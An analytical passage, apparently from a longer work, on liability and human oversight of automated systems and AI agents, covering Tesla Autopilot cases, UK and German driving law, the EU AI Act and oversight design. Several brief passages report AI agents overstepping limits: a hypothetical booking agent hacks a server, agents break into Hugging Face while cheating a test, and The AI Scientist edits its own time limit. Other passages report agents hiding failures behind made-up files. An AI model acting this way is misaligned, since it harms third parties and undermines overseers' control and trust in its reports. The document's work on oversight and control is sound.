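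A civil jury can hold both the driver and the company responsible for a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend.

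McGee settled, but the case against Tesla went to trial. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main claims about Autopilot's design: that Tesla had not restricted it to the roads it was designed for, and that its system for keeping drivers attentive was inadequate. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator. It said that pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot.

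In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, claiming that references to Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable* (Particle.news) reports that Tesla planned to appeal. Tesla also argues that a pretrial agreement could limit punitive damages to three times its share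 of the compensation, which would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million. The plaintiffs dispute this.

The jury gave the driver most of the fault, as the potential jurors in Avery's experiments did, but it also held the manufacturer partly responsible. If a company relies on drivers to pay attention, and can predict that some will look for a dropped phone, a jury may expect it to design for those drivers too. Other juries may disagree. Two California juries had found in Tesla's favour in Autopilot trials in 2023.

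### Drivers who don't have to watch

British law will go further and excuse some people in the driver's seat altogether. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" is a person in a position to control an authorised self-driving car but not controlling it. While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence arising from how it drives, for example if it runs a red light.

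The Act also changes what the person has to do. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate driving intervention". The government therefore can't authorise a car as self-driving if its safety depends on a driver constantly watching the road.

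The immunity can continue after the person takes control. Suppose a car drifts into the wrong lane and hands control to its user, who commits an offence because of where the car left them. The user is still immune if they drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver.

The user-in-charge still has several duties:

- They must respond to a "transition demand", the car's request that they take over. Once the time allowed for this has run out, they generally lose the immunity whether or not they have taken control.
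- They must be fit and qualified to drive, since the immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or licence.
- They must pay tolls, and may answer for where the car is parked if they choose to leave it there.
- They must not deliberately tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

A defendant who claims the immunity usually has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. The best evidence will probably be in the car's records. A driver who can't get or interpret those records could have the same difficulty as a subpostmaster disputing a Horizon shortfall.

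Each authorised car will have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, that is responsible for how the car drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. A 2018 law lets injured people claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was careless, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The company that runs a fleet keeps some responsibility too. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of an automated lorry that returns to its depot with mud over a sensor and leaves again at 5 a.m. If it then fails to detect another vehicle, investigators will probably ask why the depot let it out. A user-in-charge who joined the lorry that morning might not have known the sensor was dirty.

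The immunity is not yet in force. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed that self-driving cars be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but left the safety of the handover to other rules. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* says Parliament still has to approve the safety principles, and expects the remaining consultation around the turn of the year.

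Whether drivers can safely stop watching the road will depend on how long they have to respond to a transition demand. The takeover experiments showed that someone who has been reading needs time to look up and work out what is happening. If the rules allow only a few seconds, drivers will have to keep watching the road to be safe from prosecution, even though the Act says they need not.

New marketing rules will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). Companies will be able to use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" only for authorised vehicles. "Autopilot" is not on the list of protected terms in the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), but a broader offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

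Since 2017, Germany has had rules for conditional automation, in which the car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over. Under section 1b of its Road Traffic Act, drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic while the system is on, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system prompts them or if the conditions for using it obviously no longer apply. In December 2021, the German authorities approved such a system from Mercedes-Benz for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

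Under the German Act, unlike the British one, the person who switches the system on remains the driver and gets no special immunity. The duty to notice obvious problems also leaves room for argument, since a driver watching a film might miss heavy rain that a court later considers obvious. But the car must record when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when it malfunctions. These records give careful drivers some evidence in their favour.

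| | Tesla Autopilot in the Benavides case | German conditional automation | British user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person have to watch the road? | Yes | No, but they must be ready to take over and notice obvious problems | No, but they must respond to a transition demand |
| Is the person answerable in criminal law for how the car drives? | Yes, if they were at fault | Yes, if they were at fault, but they may rely on the system within its limits | Generally not, until the time to take over runs out |
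| Who compensates the victims? | The driver and the maker, according to fault | The vehicle's keeper, through insurance, without proof of fault | The insurer, without proof of fault |

Germany and Britain both make it easier for victims to get compensation without first proving that a driver was at fault. If victims could get paid only by proving that the driver was careless, their lawyers would have a strong incentive to blame the driver.

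### A chatbot that was not its own defendant

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, and Air Canada refused to pay. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words.

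British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to be the effect of Air Canada's argument and called it "a remarkable submission". In 2024 the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have followed a link from the chatbot's answer to the correct policy. The tribunal did not accept that customers had to check one part of the airline's website against another. It reasoned that the airline chose to use the chatbot and could correct its answers, while Moffatt had no reason to suspect that it was wrong. As a small claims decision, the ruling does not bind other courts.

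The case was easy in one respect, because no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. If Air Canada had paid someone to skim thousands of its answers a day, the airline would still have owed Moffatt the money. But it might have disciplined that employee for missing the mistake, and the tribunal's decision would not have protected them.

### What the EU asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act covers the people who check a machine's output before anything goes wrong. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An agent that only pays invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

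Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
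- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act doesn't provide for fining the overseer.

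These duties could reduce a mismatch. In terms of Flemisch's rule, Article 26 covers the overseer's authority, while Article 14 and the training requirement cover their ability. A bank that told an untrained junior to sign off every credit decision would be breaking the law, regardless of the junior's job description.

But a company could use the same duties to make a mismatch look legitimate. Suppose an employee oversees software that ranks 600 job applications a day. She has taken a course on automation bias and is authorized in writing to change any ranking. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 48 seconds for each application. When the software unlawfully rejects somebody, the company can produce her training certificate and say a competent person with full authority approved the decision.

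Knowing about automation bias won't give her more time to review each application. The drivers on the Volvo test track had also learned about their car's limits, and some of them still hit the obstacle. The Act requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could decide that nobody can effectively oversee 600 applications a day. But if regulators check only that a trained person was in place, the Act will mostly formalise the mismatch between her authority and her responsibility.

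The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, such as police face recognition. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them catches 60 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 16 percent. If they make the same mistakes, they miss 40 percent, as one person would alone. Two people comparing the same blurry photograph could easily be closer to the second case.

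AI agents fit these rules awkwardly. Baum and colleagues point out that the rules are based on models of oversight in which a person can intervene at identifiable moments. An agent may take many small steps that each look harmless but together cause serious harm. Baum and colleagues say that setting an agent's limits beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards would arguably comply with Article 14, but courts have not yet decided this.

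Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The AI Act also leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The Directive covers injuries and damage to personal property, but not a job applicant's lost wages.

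### Lawyers who could check and clinicians who couldn't

Professionals usually remain responsible for work they do with AI. Holding them responsible is easiest to defend when they could have checked the AI's output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz did the research but was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca did not check the citations.

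The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The two lawyers made things worse by standing by the cases after the other side and the court questioned whether the cases existed.

LoDuca was responsible for work done by a colleague and a machine, but he could have searched for each case and removed the ones he couldn't find, so he wasn't in a double bind. In a claim that the High Court in England considered in June 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities a solicitor had cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. Looking up all 45 would have taken him an hour and a half at two minutes each.

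The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator, but it also said that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such mistakes. If a partner expects juniors to file twice as many documents because they have AI, a court may therefore well ask about the workload.

A clinician often has no equivalent of a database of cases. Suppose an AI system marks a chest scan as showing early cancer, but the radiologist can't see anything wrong. She may miss a tumour if she ignores the warning, or send a healthy patient for a risky biopsy if she accepts it. She can ask a colleague or order another scan, but neither may settle the question that day. The experiment with biased AI models suggested that explanations may not help her either.

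English negligence law gives her some protection. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, though a later case added that the practice must have a logical basis. If radiologists generally order a biopsy after such a warning, and have good reasons to, she has a defence even if this patient turns out to be healthy. With a new system, there may be no accepted practice, so she could worry about liability whether she follows its warnings or ignores them.

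American law regulates clinical software partly according to how well clinicians can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. Makers therefore face more scrutiny when clinicians can check less, which is a sensible division of work. But the radiologist still can't tell from a regulator's approval whether the warning about this patient is correct.

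Whether someone can check a machine's output depends more on the task than on the profession. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter about an appointment she attended can check it against her notes, so she is in much the same position as LoDuca. A lawyer who uses software to predict whether a client will win at trial may be no better able to check the answer than the radiologist. It would be unfair to apply the same rule to all of them merely because each signed something.

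### Proposals for AI agents

Lawyers and technologists convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper in May 2026 on who should answer when an AI agent causes harm. In a Business Times column about the paper, a senior official at Singapore's government technology agency describes an agent that is told to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

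In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether the defendant owed the victims a duty to be careful, whether it failed to meet that duty, and whether the failure caused their loss. The model's developer may never have heard of the company whose server the agent hacked. The cause might be the user's instruction, a gap in the deployer's safety rules or something in the model's training, and the victims can't see the records that would help them identify it.

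A defendant needs to have been able to foresee only the general kind of harm, but few people would expect booking a class to lead to a cyberattack. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. A company that releases a similar agent now has more reason to expect that it might hack something, so it has a weaker excuse that it could not have foreseen a cyberattack.

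In an earlier Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate after a glitch. The court looked at what the programmer had intended. That approach worked because the program followed its instructions exactly, whereas nobody instructed the booking agent to hack a server.

Legislators could make companies pay for the harm their agents cause whether or not they were careless. The column objects that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would have the same exposure as one that did not, and so no reason to test. This seems mistaken. Suppose two companies' agents each carry out a million tasks. If careful testing reduces harmful errors from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the careful company pays 100 claims and the other pays 1,000. The objection is stronger against an insurance pool that charges every company the same premium.

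Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks existing legal principles can do much to assign responsibility for what AI systems do. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* traces human decisions through five layers of an AI system: its objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and continuing care once it is in use. In each layer, Hilbert would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility.

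In the case of the 18,000 false refund messages, the worker's mistaken instructions belong to the user's layer. Whoever gave the AI access to so many customers without a limit made a deployment decision, and whoever should have noticed the messages during the next six hours had a duty of continuing care. Separating these roles is a better starting point than asking only who wrote the instructions, although it doesn't assign each a percentage of the responsibility, and Hilbert does not claim it should.

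The layers apply less clearly to a clerk who only approves an agent's actions. Approval could count as continuing care, but Hilbert asks whose decision was involved, so making the clerk answer for that whole layer would be a poor reading of the framework.

Hilbert also identifies four obstacles to enforcing responsibility, and suggests some remedies:

- Several companies may contribute to one system, so it is hard to separate their shares of the harm. American law on hazardous waste can make one polluter pay the whole clean-up bill when the harm can't be divided, and he offers this as a model.
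- Victims can't see inside the system. He would let courts presume that a company had not taken adequate care when foreseeable harm occurs, unless the company shows otherwise.
- Systems change after release, for instance when somebody removes a safeguard. The person who made the change should answer for it.
- Lawsuits take years, while an AI system can affect huge numbers of people in the meantime. He wants public bodies with more technical expertise and closer links between testing and enforcement.

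The presumption about adequate care would have the opposite effect to the presumption that helped the Post Office rely on Horizon. The company with the records would have to produce them or risk losing the case. Keeping good records would burden careful companies, but less than proving what happened without them would burden a victim.

All of this assumes that someone can identify the company behind the agent. The Harvard Magazine article describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, based on how medieval English law treated dogs, foxes and wolves. That law held owners responsible for their dogs but held nobody responsible for wolves. The proposal would keep dangerous agents without an identifiable owner away from anything those agents could damage. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that would identify an agent's owner and permissions. He suggests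 that government funds or industry-funded insurance pools compensate people for harm by agents that nobody can trace to a person.

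## Changing the work so that authority and responsibility fit

A company can deal with a mismatch before it causes harm by changing the work, while courts deal with it afterward. Suppose an agent pays 600 invoices a day, and the clerk who answers for it has no time to check most of them. The company can return the task to the clerk, give the clerk real power over the agent, make the agent reliable enough to need no supervisor, or limit what it may do unsupervised.

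If the clerk pays the invoices by hand, the person who acts is also the one who answers for the outcome. But at three minutes each, 600 invoices take 30 hours, so the company would need four clerks, and they would make mistakes of their own. Returning only part of the task to the clerk costs less. The clerk could set up every new supplier, where a forgery would do the most damage, and the agent could pay existing ones.

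The clerk needs more than a pause button to have power over the agent. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could interrupt it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) object that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. The clerk also needs the employer's support, because a clerk whose manager counts every late payment against them has good reason not to press the button. The company has to accept some delays, including some that turn out to be unnecessary.

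A machine that needs no supervisor removes the mismatch for the operator. Engine computers do this for pilots, who can intervene only by refusing to take off if something seems wrong beforehand. But showing that a machine is this reliable takes a lot of testing. If each payment has a probability *p* of a harmful error, independent of the others, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 consecutive error-free payments, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 600 a day, that takes 50 working days, and somebody has to check every payment. The company would have to start again after any update that might change the error rate.

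Stopping halfway can make things worse. Passi and Singh point out that agents that nearly always work can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. If the company decides that nobody needs to watch the agent, it should also stop holding the clerk responsible for the agent's errors. British law will do much the same for people in self-driving cars.

Limiting what an agent can do is often easier than proving it reliable. The company could let the agent pay existing suppliers up to £500 and have it send all other payments to the clerk. It would also need to cap the daily total, since 600 payments of £499 come to almost £300,000. These limits make the agent less useful, and somebody has to write them and keep them up to date.

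The agent must not be able to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A company that gives an agent a spending limit should therefore set it somewhere the agent has no permission to edit, such as at the company's bank.

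### Finding mismatches before the machine arrives

A designer can find many mismatches by listing each task, who carries it out and who answers for it. The Schiphol simulation started from such a list. But a list can miss decisions that nobody thinks of as tasks, such as the agent's choice of which invoices to send to the clerk.

*Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking a description of the whole system with decision points, where a person or machine has a choice of action, and responsibility points, where they identify the consequences of their decisions. In the invoice example, the agent reaches a decision point when it matches an invoice to an order. The clerk reaches a responsibility point when considering what would happen if the payment were wrong.

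A designer could then look for decision points where nobody considers the consequences until the money has gone. The marks alone do not show whether the person at each responsibility point has enough time and information, so the designer could also check that.

Adding a machine can also create work that wasn't part of anyone's job. *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (Baber, Salmon and Waterson, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that schedules road maintenance. Either the people who manage traffic must take on maintenance scheduling, or highway engineers need a new role confirming the system's schedule. Both arrangements could require more coordination with everyone else. A highways department that budgets only for the software will have nobody to do this work.

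The tasks left to the person should also form a reasonable job. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that starts with a thorough task analysis and aims to give people a meaningful role, so that they do not become complacent or lose their skills.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo et al., 2026) finds an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining technically what happened. It also finds that a system with a human in the loop can fail in ways that person can't control. A designer who adds an approver so that somebody is legally responsible should check what else the change does.

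### Judging autonomous weapons by their mismatches

Experts met at the United Nations in 2014, 2015 and 2016 to discuss autonomous weapons. They made little progress on defining autonomy or deciding how much human control the law should require. Two groups that wanted a ban could not agree on the wording either. Article 36 wanted the operator to have "adequate contextual information", while the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted "full contextual and situational awareness".

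In 2016, researchers who favoured cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and technology work together in complex systems, proposed that regulators examine the operator and the weapon as a team. The experts would stop trying to define autonomy separately from the people involved. Regulators would list what the operator and the weapon each do, identify who answers for each result, and assess the mismatches, along with factors such as workload and the limits of the automation.

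The researchers had already listed functions this way when they compared both groups' definitions of meaningful human control with the US Department of Defense's three classes of autonomous weapon. Both definitions gave a person control over engaging a target, while the US classes gave it to the weapon. Adopting either definition would have made all three classes illegal. The list showed exactly what the two sides disagreed about, which the arguments over "adequate" and "full" had not.

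Regulators would have to consider what the responsible person could do about each mismatch. Counting mismatches wouldn't be enough, since every function the weapon performs would count as one. For example, a German system that protects vehicles from missiles launches its grenades in under 400 milliseconds. Nobody could approve each launch in that time, so regulators would need to ask what the commander knew and could control when switching the system on.

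The proposal also leaves out what many opponents of these weapons care about most, which is whether a person must be part of the decision to kill. It offers a way to judge whether the team can uphold the laws of war. Someone who thinks a machine should never make that decision would still object even if the mismatches were small. The researchers also knew of no computer simulations of people working with such weapons, so they could not say how well the method would predict failures.

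### Machines that are easier to supervise

Changing how a machine behaves can reduce the monitoring burden without taking away any of the machine's tasks. Pritchett bases her suggestions on her experience of managing people. Some of her staff copy her in on relevant emails and warn her when they may soon need help. Others say nothing until they are deep in a crisis, and then can't tell her whether they can finish the task or what help they need. She avoids giving the second group urgent or safety-critical work, and thinks most automation resembles them.

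She wants machines to do three things that good subordinates do, none of which requires social skills:

- Warn the supervisor early, before the machine reaches its limits. This gives the supervisor more time to understand the problem and take over.
- Check whether information makes sense, and report when an assumption behind the design no longer holds. A payment agent might assume that suppliers rarely change their bank details, and report that nine have done so in one morning.
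- Say whether it can finish the task and what help it needs. "I can't match this invoice to an order, please find the delivery note" is more useful than "error".

A simple check that flagged identical deliveries and prompted the user to confirm them might have helped at Dalmellington, where Horizon recorded one £8,000 delivery four times.

A machine can report a broken assumption only if its designers recognised the assumption and found a way to test it. Each new type of warning also brings false alarms, and a supervisor who gets too many will stop reading the warnings.

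An agent's reports about itself may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by making up files. They suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. For payments, the company could also compare the summary with the bank statement, which the agent doesn't write.

### Setting the rules before an agent acts

An agent may act too often for its user to approve each action, even if it reports well. Its user can instead supervise it mainly before and after it acts, which Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. The head of the research group supervises the agent that serves as her secretary this way.

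She starts by writing what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. Hers might include:

- Purposes: keep her correspondence moving, and put students ahead of journalists when both want the same hour.
- Boundaries: decline meetings if necessary, but never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group.
- Considerations for cases the rules don't settle: her duty to mentor students, and her collaborators' expectation of confidentiality.
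- Escalation triggers: ask her when a request is unfamiliar, the stakes are high, the agent is uncertain, or its decisions start to drift in one direction.

The agent then works within these rules and refers a case to her when a trigger applies. Training can make the agent more likely to follow the rules, but Baum and colleagues also want software restrictions that hold even if the agent doesn't follow them.

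Afterwards, she reviews the agent's decisions as a group. Suppose she had not thought to mention students. Each refusal that week may have been reasonable, because the slot was taken or the topic seemed minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent declined them more often than anyone else. She could not have seen this from any single refusal. She adds a rule about students, and the cycle begins again. Over time, she learns what she expects of the agent, including things she had never put into words.

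This works only if the software lets her write rules with exceptions, shows her patterns she has time to read, and applies her changes promptly. Baum and colleagues use the stages of the cycle to distinguish four types of failure.

| Failure | Example | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She didn't write a rule about students, though she should have | The research head |
| Translation | She wrote the rule, but the software can't represent it in a form the agent can use | The provider |
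| Compliance | The software contains the rule, but the agent declines students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the pattern | The research head if she skipped the review; the provider if the records were unreadable |

She may still owe the students an answer when the provider is at fault, since strict answerability doesn't depend on fault.

This paperwork could create an illusion of control. She could copy her rules from a template and tick a box each Friday to say she had reviewed the log. Baum and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that a real agenda includes reasons, a real inspection involves looking for patterns, and she remains answerable regardless of the paperwork. They think these features make it possible to identify the illusion, but do not claim that the features prevent it.

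Somebody still has to check whether the responsible person's control over the agent is an illusion, and she may be the last to notice if it is. A colleague could change one of the rules in a test copy of the agent. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, the rule isn't controlling it.

The best experimental evidence on rules written in advance comes from Yan's study, where they blocked less overreach than approving actions one at a time did. But participants supervised only one simulated day, and anticipatory oversight depends on improving the rules over many rounds. Nobody has yet shown that people would keep doing the inspections, or that the rules would get good enough. The framework also assumes one person in charge, so it needs more work before it fits a hospital or a large company.

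### Helping the people who supervise agents

The deployer can also change the supervisor's working conditions. Mitchell and colleagues collect measures from research on automation, psychology and software design:

- Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with AI and without it. Enforced breaks and shifts also reduce fatigue.
- Regular practice without AI keeps up the skills that people need to judge its work.
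- Role separation prevents anyone who benefits from an approval from being the one who gives it.
- Pre-commitment requires reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's.
- Planted errors test whether reviewers are still catching mistakes.

These measures slow the work or leave people knowing less about it. If an agent triples a person's output, working without it one day in ten reduces the total by about 7 percent. A reviewer who gains nothing from an approval may know less about the work than the colleague who asked for it. Someone who rotates every week has less time to learn an agent's usual mistakes.

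Planting errors lets the company estimate how many a reviewer catches, which it can't learn from a log of approvals. Suppose it plants 40 errors over a month and the reviewer catches 28. The best estimate is that the reviewer catches 70 percent of errors like these, but with so few tests the true figure could easily be anywhere from 55 to 82 percent. The company must make sure that planted errors can't take effect if the reviewer misses them, and it should tell reviewers how it will use the results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance.

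Most of these ideas are still proposals for people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of their own showing that rotation, practice without AI or role separation helps supervisors catch more errors. They cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that chooses tools by user satisfaction could end up with worse supervision.

Researchers have tested some related measures, with mixed results. Some of the Volvo drivers hit the obstacle despite reminders, but the drone operators made better decisions when given only a single action to accept or reject. Neither result shows whether a payments clerk would catch more errors after a week away from the agent.

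Supervisors can't make most of these changes themselves. Passi and Singh want deployers to assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. They also want deployers to have access to the records and an independent review after an incident. Gaube and colleagues would divide the work among people who correct single outputs, people who look for problems across many outputs and fix the system, and people who enforce the rules. A clerk who rejects the same mistake every day needs someone in the second role to prevent it.

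### Redesigning a medication agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to draft medication orders. The agent reads each patient's notes and test results, then proposes a drug and dose. A doctor approves or deletes the draft, and a nurse gives the approved drug. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real hospital would have to measure its own.

The agent drafts 80 orders per shift. Checking one properly takes the doctor three minutes, because she has to look up the patient's previous dose, allergies, weight and kidney function on other screens. Checking all 80 would take four hours, but she has only one hour between other duties, or 45 seconds per order. Once she approves an order, a nurse may give the drug within ten minutes.

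The doctor has the authority to delete a draft, but she then has to write the order herself, which takes six minutes, or eight hours for all 80. The hospital also tracks how quickly she approves orders. For most of the orders, she is in a double bind and answers for decisions she has no time to examine.

The hospital starts by marking the decision points. The agent chooses the drug, dose and timing, the doctor chooses whether to approve, and the nurse chooses whether to give the drug. Managers also set the doctor's workload and chose what her screen would show, and nobody had been answering for those decisions.

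It then divides the orders into three groups. Ten are for drugs such as insulin and blood thinners, where a wrong dose can quickly do serious harm. The doctor writes these herself, and the agent only warns her if her order conflicts with the patient's records.

Another 30 orders are for low-risk drugs at standard doses, such as a mild laxative. The hospital's medicines committee writes a protocol stating which patients may have them, and the agent can place these orders without the doctor's approval. It must stop and ask if a patient's record is incomplete or the patient falls outside the protocol. Each shift, a pharmacist checks three of the 30 at random, as well as any that nurses question.

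The doctor still approves the other 40, but her screen now shows the old and new doses beside the test results, and she can correct a dose without rewriting the order. Each check takes two minutes. If the agent can't find the patient's weight, it asks for it instead of drafting an order. Non-urgent orders wait 20 minutes before a nurse can act on them, so the doctor has time to change her mind.

| | Before: all 80 orders | After: 10 high-risk orders | After: 40 ordinary orders | After: 30 protocol orders |
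|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the drug and dose? | The agent | The doctor | The agent proposes, and the doctor can edit | The agent, within the protocol |
| Who answers? | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor for her check; the hospital for the screen and workload | The committee for the protocol; the pharmacist for the checks; the supplier if the agent breaks the limits |
| What must people monitor? | Every draft, using several screens | Warnings about the doctor's own order | Every draft, beside the relevant records | A sample, and any order a nurse questions |
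| How long does it take? | 3 minutes each, with 45 seconds available | 6 minutes each to write | 2 minutes each | 3 minutes for each order checked |
| How soon could a nurse give the drug? | Within 10 minutes of approval | Within 10 minutes of the doctor's order | After 20 minutes, unless urgent | After 20 minutes |

The doctor now needs 60 minutes for the high-risk orders and 80 for the ordinary ones, a total of 2 hours and 20 minutes. The hospital must give her another 80 minutes per shift, compared with the three extra hours she would have needed to check every draft under the old system. If it can't, it doesn't have enough staff to use this agent safely.

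The hospital also stops tracking approval speed and lets the doctor switch the agent off without asking a manager. Somebody has to be available to help write the orders when the agent is off, because otherwise the doctor can stop it only by taking on hours of extra work.

Before the agent places protocol orders alone, a pharmacist checks every one for 100 shifts. If the pharmacist finds no harmful errors in 3,000 orders, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful errors is below 1 in 1,000, assuming the pharmacist would have noticed any. At 30 orders per shift, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a harmful error about once every 33 shifts. That might be acceptable for a mild laxative, but not for insulin. The law may also require a clinician to approve every order, in which case the doctor would need another hour per shift to approve the 30 orders.

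The new system would still miss some errors. If the agent copied another patient's kidney result onto the doctor's screen and proposed a dose that was right for that result, she could check the dose carefully and still approve a harmful one. The hospital and the supplier should then answer for the wrong result, while she explains what she saw. A link to the laboratory's original report, with the patient's name on it, would let her catch the mistake. If each report takes 30 seconds to open, checking all 40 drafts this way would add another 20 minutes to her shift.
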